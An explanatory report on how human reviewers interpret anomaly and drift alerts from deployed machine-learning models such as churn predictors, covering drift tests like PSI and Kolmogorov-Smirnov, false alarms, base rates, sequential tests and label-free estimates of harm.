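# Human review of anomalies in deployed AI: telling real change from noise, faulty data and attack

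## What an anomaly alert says and what the reviewer must decide

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from what is normal, such as a card payment far above a customer's usual spending or a machine that vibrates more than it should. Statisticians first looked for such observations to discard them, since a few odd values can distort an average. Organisations now also use the technique to monitor deployed AI systems, because a model that scores loan applicants or flags suspect payments keeps running when its data go wrong, but its output gets worse.

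Monitoring software compares the system's inputs, outputs and results with what it expects. An anomaly is a data point, or a batch of data, that departs from that expectation, and an alert is the message that the software sends when an anomaly crosses a threshold. The alert gives the size of the departure and usually the variable in which it occurred. It gives no cause. Finding one is the job of a reviewer, who may be an on-call engineer, a fraud analyst, a plant operator or a clinician. The reviewer's recorded judgement, the verdict, can take five values: chance, real change in customers or surroundings, data fault, attack, or undetermined. (A data fault is a wrong recorded value that comes from a sensor or a data pipeline while the world stayed the same.)

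The reviewer's conclusion then affects how the system runs. A team may retrain the model on fresh data if it thinks customers' habits have changed, but if it thinks the pipeline is faulty, it repairs that and leaves the model alone.

### What the software compares

A churn model predicts which customers will leave. Its features, or input variables, might be a customer's age, payment method and recent page visits. Its label, the true outcome it tried to predict, comes late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses public data from a music streaming service, where the model scores a subscription seven days before it expires and a customer counts as lost after 30 days without renewal, so it takes 37 days to learn whether a prediction was right. Fraud may surface only with a complaint or a chargeback, and a loan default may surface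 only months after the loan.

Some labels never arrive because the system acts on its own predictions. If a hospital steps in early with a patient the model flagged, nobody finds out whether that patient would otherwise have come back. Some teams avoid this by making predictions for a small control group and not acting on them, according to *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study based on seven focus groups with 37 people who develop or run such systems. Other teams cannot do this because regulators or the business would not accept withholding the treatment.

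Until labels come in, a team has only features and predictions. The software therefore keeps reference data from a period when the team knew that the model worked, and compares each new batch, often a day's or a week's worth, with that data. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the input features X. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between those features and the true label Y. For example, it is feature drift if customers visit fewer pages than last month, and concept drift if customers with ten page visits a week used to stay but now leave. The team can't detect that concept drift from page visits alone.

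Most alerts come from one of four kinds of check. A drift test compares the distribution of a whole batch with that of the reference data, so it can flag a batch in which every customer looks ordinary alone. Out-of-distribution detection flags single inputs that lie far from anything in the training data. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, count novel inputs, random or corrupted inputs, drifted data and malicious inputs all as out-of-distribution. These are nearly all the causes a reviewer has to choose from.

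Data validation applies fixed rules, such as that an age must lie between 0 and 120 or that a certain column may not be empty. A broken rule is stronger evidence of a data fault than a drift alert is. However, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring research, notes that deliberately poisoned data can break a rule too. Faulty data can also pass the rules, since a zero in the column for page visits is a valid value but may still be wrong.

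Finally, performance tracking compares predictions with labels, which is the most direct check but also the slowest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a compromise that fills in missing labels with predictions and uses a small set of true labels to correct the resulting bias. The method is designed to detect harmful shifts, meaning changes in the data that make the model's decisions worse by more than a stated tolerance.

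In practice, teams rely on monitoring predictions. Participants in six of the seven focus groups tracked them, while only two groups had written validation rules for features. One team expected its model to classify about 5% of cases as positive. If that figure jumped to 20%, a participant told Leest and colleagues, "either something is wrong with our population or something is wrong with the model". Such a check cannot determine which of the two is the cause.

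### The fall in page visits

This report uses the opening example from Leest and colleagues' survey throughout. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop in the logs that feed a shop's churn model, and a drift alert fires on that feature. Leest and colleagues offer three explanations, each with its own remedy. This report adds the one in the last row of the table.

| Explanation | What happened | Verdict | Fitting response |
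|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing campaign | A campaign for older shoppers skews the traffic for a while | Real change, passing and harmless | Wait |
| Competitor's sale | A rival's flash sale changes how younger users behave | Real change that breaks the model's assumptions | Retrain |
| Broken pipeline | A silent change in the data format, plus out-of-date features, corrupts the input | Data fault | Repair the pipeline |
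| Hostile traffic | Automated accounts pose as young customers | Attack | Block the accounts and keep their data out of retraining |

Extra traffic can produce a fall if the feature is an average per account. An attacker who registers thousands of accounts with false young ages, and has each one open only a page or two, lowers the average while the real young customers browse as before. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort monitoring into six categories and separate checks on whether a system works as intended from checks on attacks and misuse. The fall in page visits could belong to either category until someone knows its cause. If separate teams cover the two, it may be unclear who should handle the alert.

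Chance is a further possibility behind any alert, since some fire when nothing has changed at all.

A better statistical test cannot identify the cause of an anomaly from the recorded inputs alone. In the streaming study, Leest and colleagues describe two ways in which recorded listening activity can fall. Users may lose interest, or an identifier mismatch may stop the pipeline from matching users to their listening events (a failed join, in database terms), so that it fills their activity counts with zeros. Both can produce the same decline in the feature, but users' behaviour has changed only in the first case, where more customers are about to leave. The labels would help to tell the two apart, but they arrive 37 days later. Until then the engineer needs context, meaning information from outside the model's inputs, predictions and labels, such as error logs from the pipeline, the age of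 the stored features, the marketing department's calendar and news about competitors.

### Cause, harm and action

In their survey, Leest and colleagues define monitoring as interpreting metrics to detect failures, diagnose causes, assess impact and prescribe corrections. Software does most of the detecting, so the reviewer must decide what caused the anomaly, whether it harms the model's decisions, and what the team should do. These are separate decisions, because a confirmed fault may do no harm and a harmful one may not need an immediate fix.

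A mistake about the cause of an anomaly can make an estimate of its harm badly wrong. Leest and colleagues tested this with two standard methods for estimating a model's performance before the true outcomes are known. Importance weighting takes old customers whose outcomes are known and gives more weight to those who resemble the new batch, which makes sense if the customers themselves have changed. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and uses the old record's outcome, which makes sense if only the way the data is recorded has changed. They used both methods to estimate a churn model's F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged customers who really leave) with recall (the share of leavers whom the model flags).

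| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers really became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join zeroed the activity of half the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method estimates performance well when its assumption about the cause holds. When the assumption fails, its estimate is less accurate than assuming that performance hasn't changed. When both causes are present, neither method beats that baseline. A reviewer who misjudges the cause and chooses the method to match will get an estimate of the damage that looks precise but is further from the truth than assuming no change.

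A reviewer can also diagnose a fault correctly and still misjudge how much harm it does. The same researchers planted five faults in twelve weeks of streaming data and followed a churn model through it. In week 6, the join to the user profile table failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed lookup table for payment methods was doing more damage. An engineer who found both faults and ranked them by the number of records affected could easily have fixed the less harmful one first.

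In Week 12, the pipeline was serving increasingly old snapshots of listening activity. This was a data fault, but restoring fresh snapshots lowered the F1 score because the loss of recall outweighed the gain in precision. Whether the repair would be a mistake depends on how the company uses the predictions. If it spends a lot on every customer the model flags, it might prefer the higher precision despite the lower recall.

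Harm can also be clear when its cause is unknown. In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply. The fall also occurred without the planted faults, so they did not cause it. It coincided with a near doubling of the churn rate from the week before, and the authors do not establish why. Their own estimation method missed the fall. The right verdict in such a week is "undetermined", and the team still has to decide whether to keep using the model. All of this evidence comes from one dataset with artificial faults, so it shows that knowing the cause, the harm or the remedy may not settle the other two, but not how often this happens.

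Retraining can be the wrong choice even when a change is real and is hurting the model, because the change may be temporary. A focus group participant told Leest and colleagues that passing events often get into the team's training data. The model adapts to the event, and its performance drops when the event ends. The survey pairs the competitor's sale in the running example with retraining, but a model that has learned from the week of a flash sale may be wrong the week after, when the sale is over.

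A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a harmless decision. If the reviewer blames the marketing campaign for an anomaly caused by a minor pipeline fault, the team waits, and waiting does little harm this time. But the log now contains a wrong diagnosis, and the fault is still in the pipeline.

### How much of the work people still do

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, including 37 academic publications and 39 websites of monitoring tools; the rest are mostly preprints. It divides monitoring into six stages: defining what to watch, observing, detecting, notifying, analysing and responding. Software runs most detection techniques and sends alerts automatically. People choose the metrics at the start and return at the analysis stage to read logs and examine subgroups of customers, sometimes with partly automated tools.

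Naveed and colleagues found few kinds of automatic response, mainly retraining and filters that block or mask forbidden output from generative models. Both usually carry out a preset action regardless of the diagnosis. A system that retrained itself on every drift alert would do so after both the competitor's sale and the broken pipeline, and in the second case it would train on corrupted data.

Thirty-one sources mention the difficulty of tracing a problem to its root, more than mention any other difficulty. The tracing is hard partly because monitoring tools cover only parts of the system. The review splits a production system into five layers, from data preparation to the business application that uses the predictions. None of the 94 sources monitors all five, and eight monitor four. Only two monitor concept drift, the change most likely to make a model wrong.

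One focus group participant told Leest and colleagues that watching a metric rise and fall is not hard, but "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down." Teams ask business analysts what is going on, because the analysts follow the market every day and know about the campaign or the supply problem. In another case, it took what a participant called a busy two weeks to trace a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the step that brings in source data. The teams did record such changes, but the records were not linked to the alerts. Rao and colleagues list how far people should continue to check what monitoring software finds as one of the field's open questions.

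The evidence that any of these tools work is weak. Of the 94 sources, 78 present an approach or a tool, and 45 of those give no formal evaluation. Another 24 report tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated their monitoring in live production. Only two of the 78 ran a user study with practitioners, so the review contains almost no measurements of whether people who receive these alerts find the right cause. Naveed and colleagues did not grade the quality of their sources or check the reported results. Their counts also cover only published work, and some companies may have tested their monitoring carefully without publishing anything.

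## Chance variation: alerts when nothing has changed

Measurements vary even when the process behind them stays the same. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a control chart in 1924 to deal with this variation in manufacturing. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* describes the method as recording how a process usually performs, calculating limits from that record, and investigating measurements that fall outside them. A drift test uses a model's reference data in much the same way.

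Such limits always produce some false alarms. If the data are normally distributed and the limits are three standard deviations from the average, a stable process still produces a point outside them about once in 370 measurements, according to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (SPC is statistical process control). A shop that charts 100 features a day would therefore get a false alarm about every four days.

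Noise is the variation that an unchanged process produces. Some of the shop's younger customers open two pages a week and others open thirty, so a batch will sometimes contain unusually many customers who open few pages, just by chance. If that sets off the drift alert, the right verdict is "chance", because every record is correct and no customer's behavior has changed.

A single strange record needs a different check from batch-wide noise, which leaves no odd record to look up. Suppose one customer appears to have opened 900 pages in a week. If the customer did, the record is rare but valid, and deleting it would lose true information. If the pipeline counted each click many times, the record is a data fault that will probably recur. The reviewer can look that customer up in the raw click log. A valid record may still need attention, because the model may handle it badly. Huyen (2022),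 in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, separates outliers, which are unusual data, from edge cases, on which a model performs much worse than usual.

Regular cycles can also cause alerts when nothing has changed. Huyen gives an example with a weekly pattern, in which day 15 looks like a shift if the reference data cover days 9 to 14, but ordinary if they cover days 1 to 14. Such an alert may go away after a day or two, but it will return the next week unless someone extends the reference data.

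### Two common drift tests

The population stability index (PSI) is the most widely used measure of change in credit scoring, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. It sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share of records in each:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of the reference data in bin j, Pⱼ is the share of the new batch in that bin, and ln is the natural logarithm. A bin adds to the total whether its share has grown or shrunk. For the fall in page visits, the calculation might look like this:

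| Page visits per week | Reference share (q) | New share (P) | P − q | ln(P / q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| 3–5 | 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| 6–10 | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| Over 10 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |

The shop's PSI is 0.103, which is a small change by a common rule of thumb. The rule treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one.

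The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. For a given number of page visits, say five, it finds the share of customers at or below that number in each dataset. In the table these shares are 50% and 65%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The test repeats this for every value and keeps the largest gap. It then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if both sets of customers came from the same population. A common setting raises an alert when the p-value is below 5%. The test handles one feature at a time and needs values that have an order, so it suits page visits but not payment methods, while PSI works for both.

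### Why small batches raise PSI

The rule of thumb for PSI does not account for the size of the batch. The new shares in the table give a PSI of 0.103 whether they came from 40 customers or 200. An unchanged population would produce a PSI at least that high about one time in four with 40 customers, but only about one time in 8,000 with 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does adjust for size. At the 5% level, the largest gap must exceed roughly 21 points with 40 customers but only 10 points with 200.

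A small batch almost never matches the reference shares exactly, and every mismatch raises PSI. When nothing has changed and the reference data are plentiful, PSI averages about (number of bins − 1) / batch size. With ten bins and 50 customers that is 0.18, close to the alert threshold of 0.2 that some teams use. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty. With ten equally likely bins and 50 customers, chance alone leaves a bin empty in about 5% of batches.

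*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms in a simulation using Adult Income, a public dataset with about 30,000 usable records and 14 features. Singh drew a random batch from this dataset for each of 30 simulated days and repeated the exercise five times. Every batch came from the reference distribution, so every alert was false.

| Batch size | Average PSI of one unchanged feature (formula, ten bins) | Days with a false PSI alert, out of 30 (Singh) |
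|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 1.6 |

The false alerts decline as batches grow, as the theory predicts, but there are more of them than it can explain. If a day counts as an alert day whenever any of the 14 features has a PSI above 0.2, the usual approximation predicts about seven alert days with batches of 100 and almost none with batches of 150. Rare values in some columns may account for the difference. Singh advises using PSI only with batches of more than about 200, but that figure may not hold for other data.

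Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a better way to set the threshold. The monitoring team simulates thousands of batches of its usual size from the reference shares, calculates the PSI of each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. This threshold accounts for both the batch size and the number of bins.

Singh also tested four other detectors, and those results are harder to trust. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, set at 5%, raised false alerts on 0 to 0.4 days out of 30. Even a single test at that level should average 1.5 false-alert days, and tests on 14 features should produce more. Singh doesn't explain the gap, so the recommendation of the test as a reliable default needs better support.

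### Many features, many days

An unchanged feature tested daily at the 5% significance level sets off a false alert on one day in 20, on average. With 100 independent, unchanged features, that makes an average of five false alerts a day, and fewer than 1% of days pass without any. If the features are related, the average is still five, but the false alerts come in clusters, so there may be none for several days and then twenty at once. A reviewer could easily mistake such a cluster for strong evidence of a real change when it comes from a single batch that happened to be unusual by chance.

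The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 features the threshold becomes 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. This keeps the chance of any false alert on a given day to 5% at most, but makes small real changes harder to detect. In Singh's tables, the number of alert days is the same with and without the correction for all three tests to which Singh applied it, although Singh reports that it greatly reduced false alarms. Singh also used the wrong corrected threshold, 0.007, when 0.05 / 14 is about 0.0036.

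Repeated testing over time produces false alerts even after a proper correction for testing many features. A 5% chance of a false alert each day means about 18 days with false alerts a year.

### How many alerts are real

The share of alerts that are real also depends on how often real changes happen. Suppose 1 window (the period one batch covers) in 100 contains a real shift, and the detector catches 90% of shifts and raises a false alert in 5% of the other windows. Out of 10,000 windows, 100 contain a shift, and 90 of those set off an alert. The other 9,900 produce 495 false alerts. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are real.

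A more sensitive detector would hardly help. Even if it caught every shift, the share of alerts that reflect a real change would rise only to 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that share to 65%.

The 5% is the chance of an alert when nothing has changed. In the example, 85% of alerts occur when nothing has changed. These two probabilities are easy to confuse, as Huyen's notes do when they explain a statistically significant difference as one that is very unlikely to be a random fluctuation.

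*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about computer security. Axelsson imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 but also flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it could flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson expected security staff to learn quickly to ignore a detector that was usually wrong, a tendency now called alert fatigue.

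The result depends heavily on how often we assume real shifts occur. If 1 window in 10 contained one, two thirds of the alerts in the first example would be real. Few teams know this rate for their own data, but a log of past verdicts would give them a rough estimate.

### Tests that allow for repeated looks

An ordinary significance test assumes that someone fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. Monitoring software looks again whenever new data arrive, which makes false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, a study of language models that grade the output of other AI systems, Li (2026) re-ran a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% of such streams in a second dataset.

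Sequential tests avoid this problem. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) defines a sequential test as one whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the monitoring runs. The paper also considers splitting an ordinary test's error allowance across all the times someone might look. This also controls false alarms, but it is less likely to detect a real change because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive tests.

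*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that many sequential tests work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The software starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new observation before seeing it. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair, so the software gains nothing on average. The chance that its money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. Software that raises an alert at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one while nothing has changed. If the data have changed, the software can learn the new pattern and win.

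Farran compared a test of this kind with seven common detectors at their default settings, using 10,000 synthetic streams. Nothing changed in the first 2,500 observations of each stream.

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Average delay, sudden change everywhere | Average delay, change that starts in part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farran's sequential test | 3.8% | 77 observations | 1,919 observations |
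| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 115 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 16 | 656 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 70 |

The short delays of KSWIN and Page-Hinkley mean little, because both had almost always raised a false alarm before the change. ADWIN, which adjusts the length of its window as data arrive, did better than the sequential test on every measure here. However, ADWIN's false alarm rate can grow as the stream gets longer, while the sequential test's cannot exceed the limit as long as the data assumed to be stable are stable, which they would not be if they had a weekly cycle.

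Calibration matters as much as the choice of detector. After Li set the threshold for Page-Hinkley using streams without drift, its false alarms fell to 8% on one dataset and 3% on the other, but it caught a subtle real change in only 8% and 40% of runs. Li's sequential test caught the same change in 97% and 83% of runs, with false alarms at about 3%. In *What Changed?* (2026), a sequential test raised no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect changes. The extra delay from a sequential test therefore ranges from slight to very large, depending on the change and the detector it is compared with.

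Farran's test and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which looks for harm to the model's performance, both need true outcomes. For a churn model like the one in the streaming study, these would arrive 37 days late. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* keeps the limit on false alarms with only a few true labels.

A team that monitors many features might prefer to limit the share of its alerts that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that limiting this share conflicts with the usual practice of rating a detector by its average time to a false alarm. If that average is finite and nothing ever changes, the detector will eventually raise an alert, which must be false. If the team stops to act on that first alert, 100% of its alerts so far are false,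 even if the alert took 10,000 observations to appear.

One solution is to let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. A team that accepts an expected 10% share of false alerts over 100 days would set the rate at 0.1% per day. This works even if the features are not independent. A team can instead fix the limit on the share of false alerts, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that the alert threshold then rises over time, so a late change can take very long to detect.

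### What a reviewer can do about noise

The simplest check is to wait for a second window. In the example where 15% of alerts are real, a second alert in the next window raises the chance of a real shift to 77%, and no alert lowers it to 2%. These figures assume that the shift lasts and that chance affects the two windows independently. The second window should contain only new data, because pooling it with the first would keep any chance excess that set off the first alert in the total.

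A larger sample also helps. Some platforms can merge hourly statistics into daily ones, which smooths out chance variation, but Huyen warns that running totals can hide a short dip in accuracy. With very large samples, tests can flag real differences that are too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers, of whom 50.5% are men, compared with 50% in the reference data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the difference is almost certainly not noise, but its PSI would be only about 0.0001.

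Agreement between related features is weaker evidence of a real change than it seems. If younger customers really are browsing less, their page visits and time on the site should both fall, but both will also fall in a batch that happens to contain too many light browsers. Data on different customers, such as the next day's visitors, are a better check. If page visits fall but time on the site does not, the reviewer has some reason to suspect the page counter.

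Waiting is costly if the change is real. Suppose a real change would cost the shop $10,000 a day and an investigation costs $500. If there is a 15% chance that the alert is real, waiting a day costs $1,500 on average, so the reviewer should investigate at once. If the change would cost only $1,000 a day, waiting a day costs $150 on average and is probably worth it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to security alarms, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

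A second window without an alert is also less reassuring when the change is small. Singh shifted the ages in the data gradually over ten days. PSI raised an alert on 84% of those days when the full shift was 20 years, but on only 40% when it was 5 years. For the 5-year shift, the first alert came after 5.2 days on average. A reviewer who then waited one more day could easily see no alert and close the case while the drift continued.

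## Real change in customers or surroundings

An anomaly that persists in fresh data is unlikely to be chance. It may be a real change, meaning that the records are correct and the customers or their surroundings have changed. If so, the reviewer has to find out whether the change harms the model, because many real changes do not. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simple example. If one feature is pure noise, a shift in that feature changes the data but gives no reason to expect worse predictions.

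### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Covariate shift is feature drift without concept drift. The distribution of the features, P(X), changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the shop may attract more customers in their twenties, while a 25-year-old who opens ten pages a week is as likely to leave as before.

In label shift, the share of each outcome, P(Y), changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose the shop raises its delivery charge and twice as many customers leave, but the leavers have the same mix of ages and page visits as earlier leavers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) lists both types as possible causes of a rise in a model's error.

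In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, for instance because a rival's offer persuades customers to leave who would otherwise have stayed.

Label shift can make a model's predictions badly wrong while barely changing its inputs. Suppose 60% of leavers and 20% of stayers open fewer than three pages a week. If 10% of all customers leave, a customer with so few page visits has a 25% chance of leaving. If 20% leave, that chance is 43%. A model that still predicts 25% is far too low, yet the share of customers with few page visits has risen only from 24% to 28%. This label shift is also concept drift, because P(Y | X) has changed too.

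Changes also differ in speed and duration. A change can be sudden, as when people start wearing masks in a pandemic and their faces become harder for software to recognise. It can also be gradual, as when a customer base ages over several years, or recurring, as in the weeks before Christmas. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) argues that the response should depend on these characteristics, and that current detection methods do little to reveal them.

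### When a real change is harmless

Leest and colleagues compare two campaigns. In one, the shop advertises to young people and gains younger customers, which changes the age feature. Customers are as satisfied as before, so the model's rule for predicting who will leave still holds. In the other, a rival advertises a new product line to young people. The shop's young customers open fewer pages and switch to the rival, so the rule is now wrong for them. Features drift in both cases, and without labels a drift alert does not show which drift is harmful.

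The alert flags a different feature in each case, but this is a weak clue because average page visits will also fall if the shop's own campaign attracts casual browsers.

A model whose rule still holds can also become less accurate overall if the mix of customers changes. Suppose the churn model is wrong about 25% of customers under 30 and 10% of older ones. If the campaign raises the share of under-30s from 30% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 14.5% to 17.5%, although the error rate within each age group stays the same. If the model were more accurate for younger customers than for older ones, the same campaign would lower the overall error rate.

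Both effects appear in US census data. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) trained a model on Californians to predict income and then applied it elsewhere. The average inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. The size of an input shift therefore doesn't determine whether errors rise or fall. This comparison is between places, but the same problem arises when one shop's customers change over time.

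In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 14 datasets, each with a known shift. Half of the shifts were harmful. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, is a pretrained model that makes predictions for a new table of data without further training. In one census dataset, the shift made the predictions 9.4 percentage points more accurate, but 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm every time.

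Two of the datasets come from hospitals. In the one on readmission of diabetes patients, accuracy rose by 2.3 points after the shift. In Camelyon17, which contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, accuracy fell by 8.9 points. Four of the existing detectors raised an alarm on every shifted batch from both datasets, so a hospital that used one of them would learn that its data had changed, but not whether its patients were getting worse predictions.

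Whether a shift counts as harmful depends partly on how large a fall in accuracy is tolerated. Nguyen and colleagues set the limit at about 4.8 points. Accuracy on a bank marketing dataset fell by 4.4 points, so they classed the shift as harmless. Every detector raised an alarm on more than half of the dataset's batches, and the study counts these as false alarms. A bank that cares about a loss of four points would want them.

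### Estimating harm before the labels arrive

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* defines a harmful shift with this inequality:

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t > R₀ + ε

Here Rₜ is the model's expected loss in period t (its error rate, for example), R₀ is its loss under normal conditions, and ε is the tolerance. The left side is the average loss since monitoring began, so a long period of normal performance delays the alarm. Suppose the churn model's error rate jumps from 15% to 20% after 100 normal days, and the shop tolerates an extra 2 points. The average passes 17% only after 67 bad days, even if the shop learns every outcome immediately. After a normal year, the alarm would take 244 bad days. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead tests the risk at each point in time. This suits sudden changes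 better, but a brief bad spell can also cause an alarm.

Both tests need true outcomes. Amoukou and colleagues replace these with a second model that estimates the size of the first model's error on each record. They train the second model on old records with known outcomes, then use other labelled records to choose a cut-off for its estimates, above which the first model usually makes a large error. In deployment, the software tracks the share of new records with estimates above the cut-off and raises an alarm if that share rises by more than chance and the tolerance allow. The second model can estimate error sizes poorly, as long as it ranks most records in the right order.

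Amoukou and colleagues tested this on natural shifts by training an income model for each US state on 2014 data and applying it to the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. Their method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 records after the shift began, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error caught 1%. On four other datasets the method caught 83%, but there they had left certain groups out of the first model's training data and later brought them back. That setup favours a method designed to find groups on which a model does badly.

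The method's limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that records the second model wrongly flags will not become more common in deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their tests, but a team without labels cannot check whether it holds.

Concept drift is harder to detect. If a rival's offer makes customers leave without first changing their page visits, the second model receives the same inputs as before and produces the same estimates. Label-free methods can detect the rival's campaign only if it also changes the inputs, and then they must rely on how such inputs related to customers leaving in the past.

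Nguyen and colleagues' own detector, CALD, has the same limit. It briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict the model's original predictions for a new batch while staying correct on some labelled old records. These requirements conflict when the new records resemble the old ones. CALD raises an alarm when the new records are so different that the retrained model can easily meet both.

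CALD caught at least 99% of shifted batches on six of the seven harmful datasets and 71% on the other, using whichever of two underlying models did better on each dataset. On five of the seven harmless datasets, it correctly raised no alarm for 76% to 100% of batches, but on the other two it wrongly raised one for 92% and 98%. The researchers tuned one setting for each dataset using data they already knew to be shifted, which a monitoring team could not do. They report similar average detection with a fixed setting.

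*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also uses disagreement, but its method does not need the training data after deployment. This matters in healthcare, where privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping patients' records for that purpose.

When change is gradual, the newest records can be linked step by step to the labelled training data. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) does this by matching each batch of records to the one before it. The matches become less certain as the chain grows, and the method uses that uncertainty to choose which records an expert should label.

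### Buying a few labels

Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, present a policy for deciding when to pay an expert for a label. They first released the policy, MLDemon, in 2021. It works as follows:

1. The software calculates an anomaly score for each new record. In most of the tests, it compared the model's confidence on the latest 75 records with its confidence on the 75 before them.
2. It ranks this score against all earlier scores.
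3. It converts the rank into a labelling rate, so that unusual data lead to more labels. The budget sets the highest rate, and the error that the team will accept in its estimate of accuracy sets the lowest.
4. It estimates the model's accuracy from the most recent labels. If the estimate is far from the minimum that the team accepts, the software can buy fewer labels, because a rough estimate is then enough.

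MLDemon keeps requesting labels even when the inputs look normal, so it has some protection against concept drift that the inputs do not show. An earlier policy, Request-and-Reverify, requests labels only when the inputs look unusual and can miss such a change indefinitely. On eight data streams, several with artificial drift, MLDemon's accuracy estimates had about 20% less error than Request-and-Reverify's when labels were scarce. MLDemon did best of three policies in 19 of 24 comparisons. Its estimates are still rough because the tests used only the latest 15 labels, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points if the true accuracy is 85%.

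Ginart and colleagues assume that experts answer immediately and are always right. The first assumption fails for the shop's churn model, because no expert knows today whether a customer will leave next month. Buying labels suits tasks where someone can already find the answer by looking, such as deciding whether a comment is abusive.

Later work reduces the number of labels needed or makes better use of them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tests a monitor that receives one true label and 15 unlabelled records at each step, and uses another model to predict the missing labels. In an image test, the average loss passed the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, while one that used only the true labels did so at step 800. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the loss passed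 the limit at step 280, and the two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. The predicted labels brought the alarms forward by 30 to 40 steps, but most of the delay remained, even though the default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) use drift signals to decide how many labels to request, but choose the records at random from a recent window. They add a margin to the error rate in this sample to get an upper limit on the model's current error rate. If the limit is within the tolerance, the system keeps running. Otherwise it passes cases to people or declines to predict while the team considers stronger measures. The sample must be random because a sample of suspicious records would probably overstate the error rate.

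The margin between the observed error rate and its upper limit shrinks slowly as labels accumulate. For a single check at 95% confidence, a standard formula gives an observed error rate of 15% an upper limit of 27% with 100 labels and 19% with 1,000. Lamaakal and colleagues need a wider margin because their limit must hold through repeated checks.

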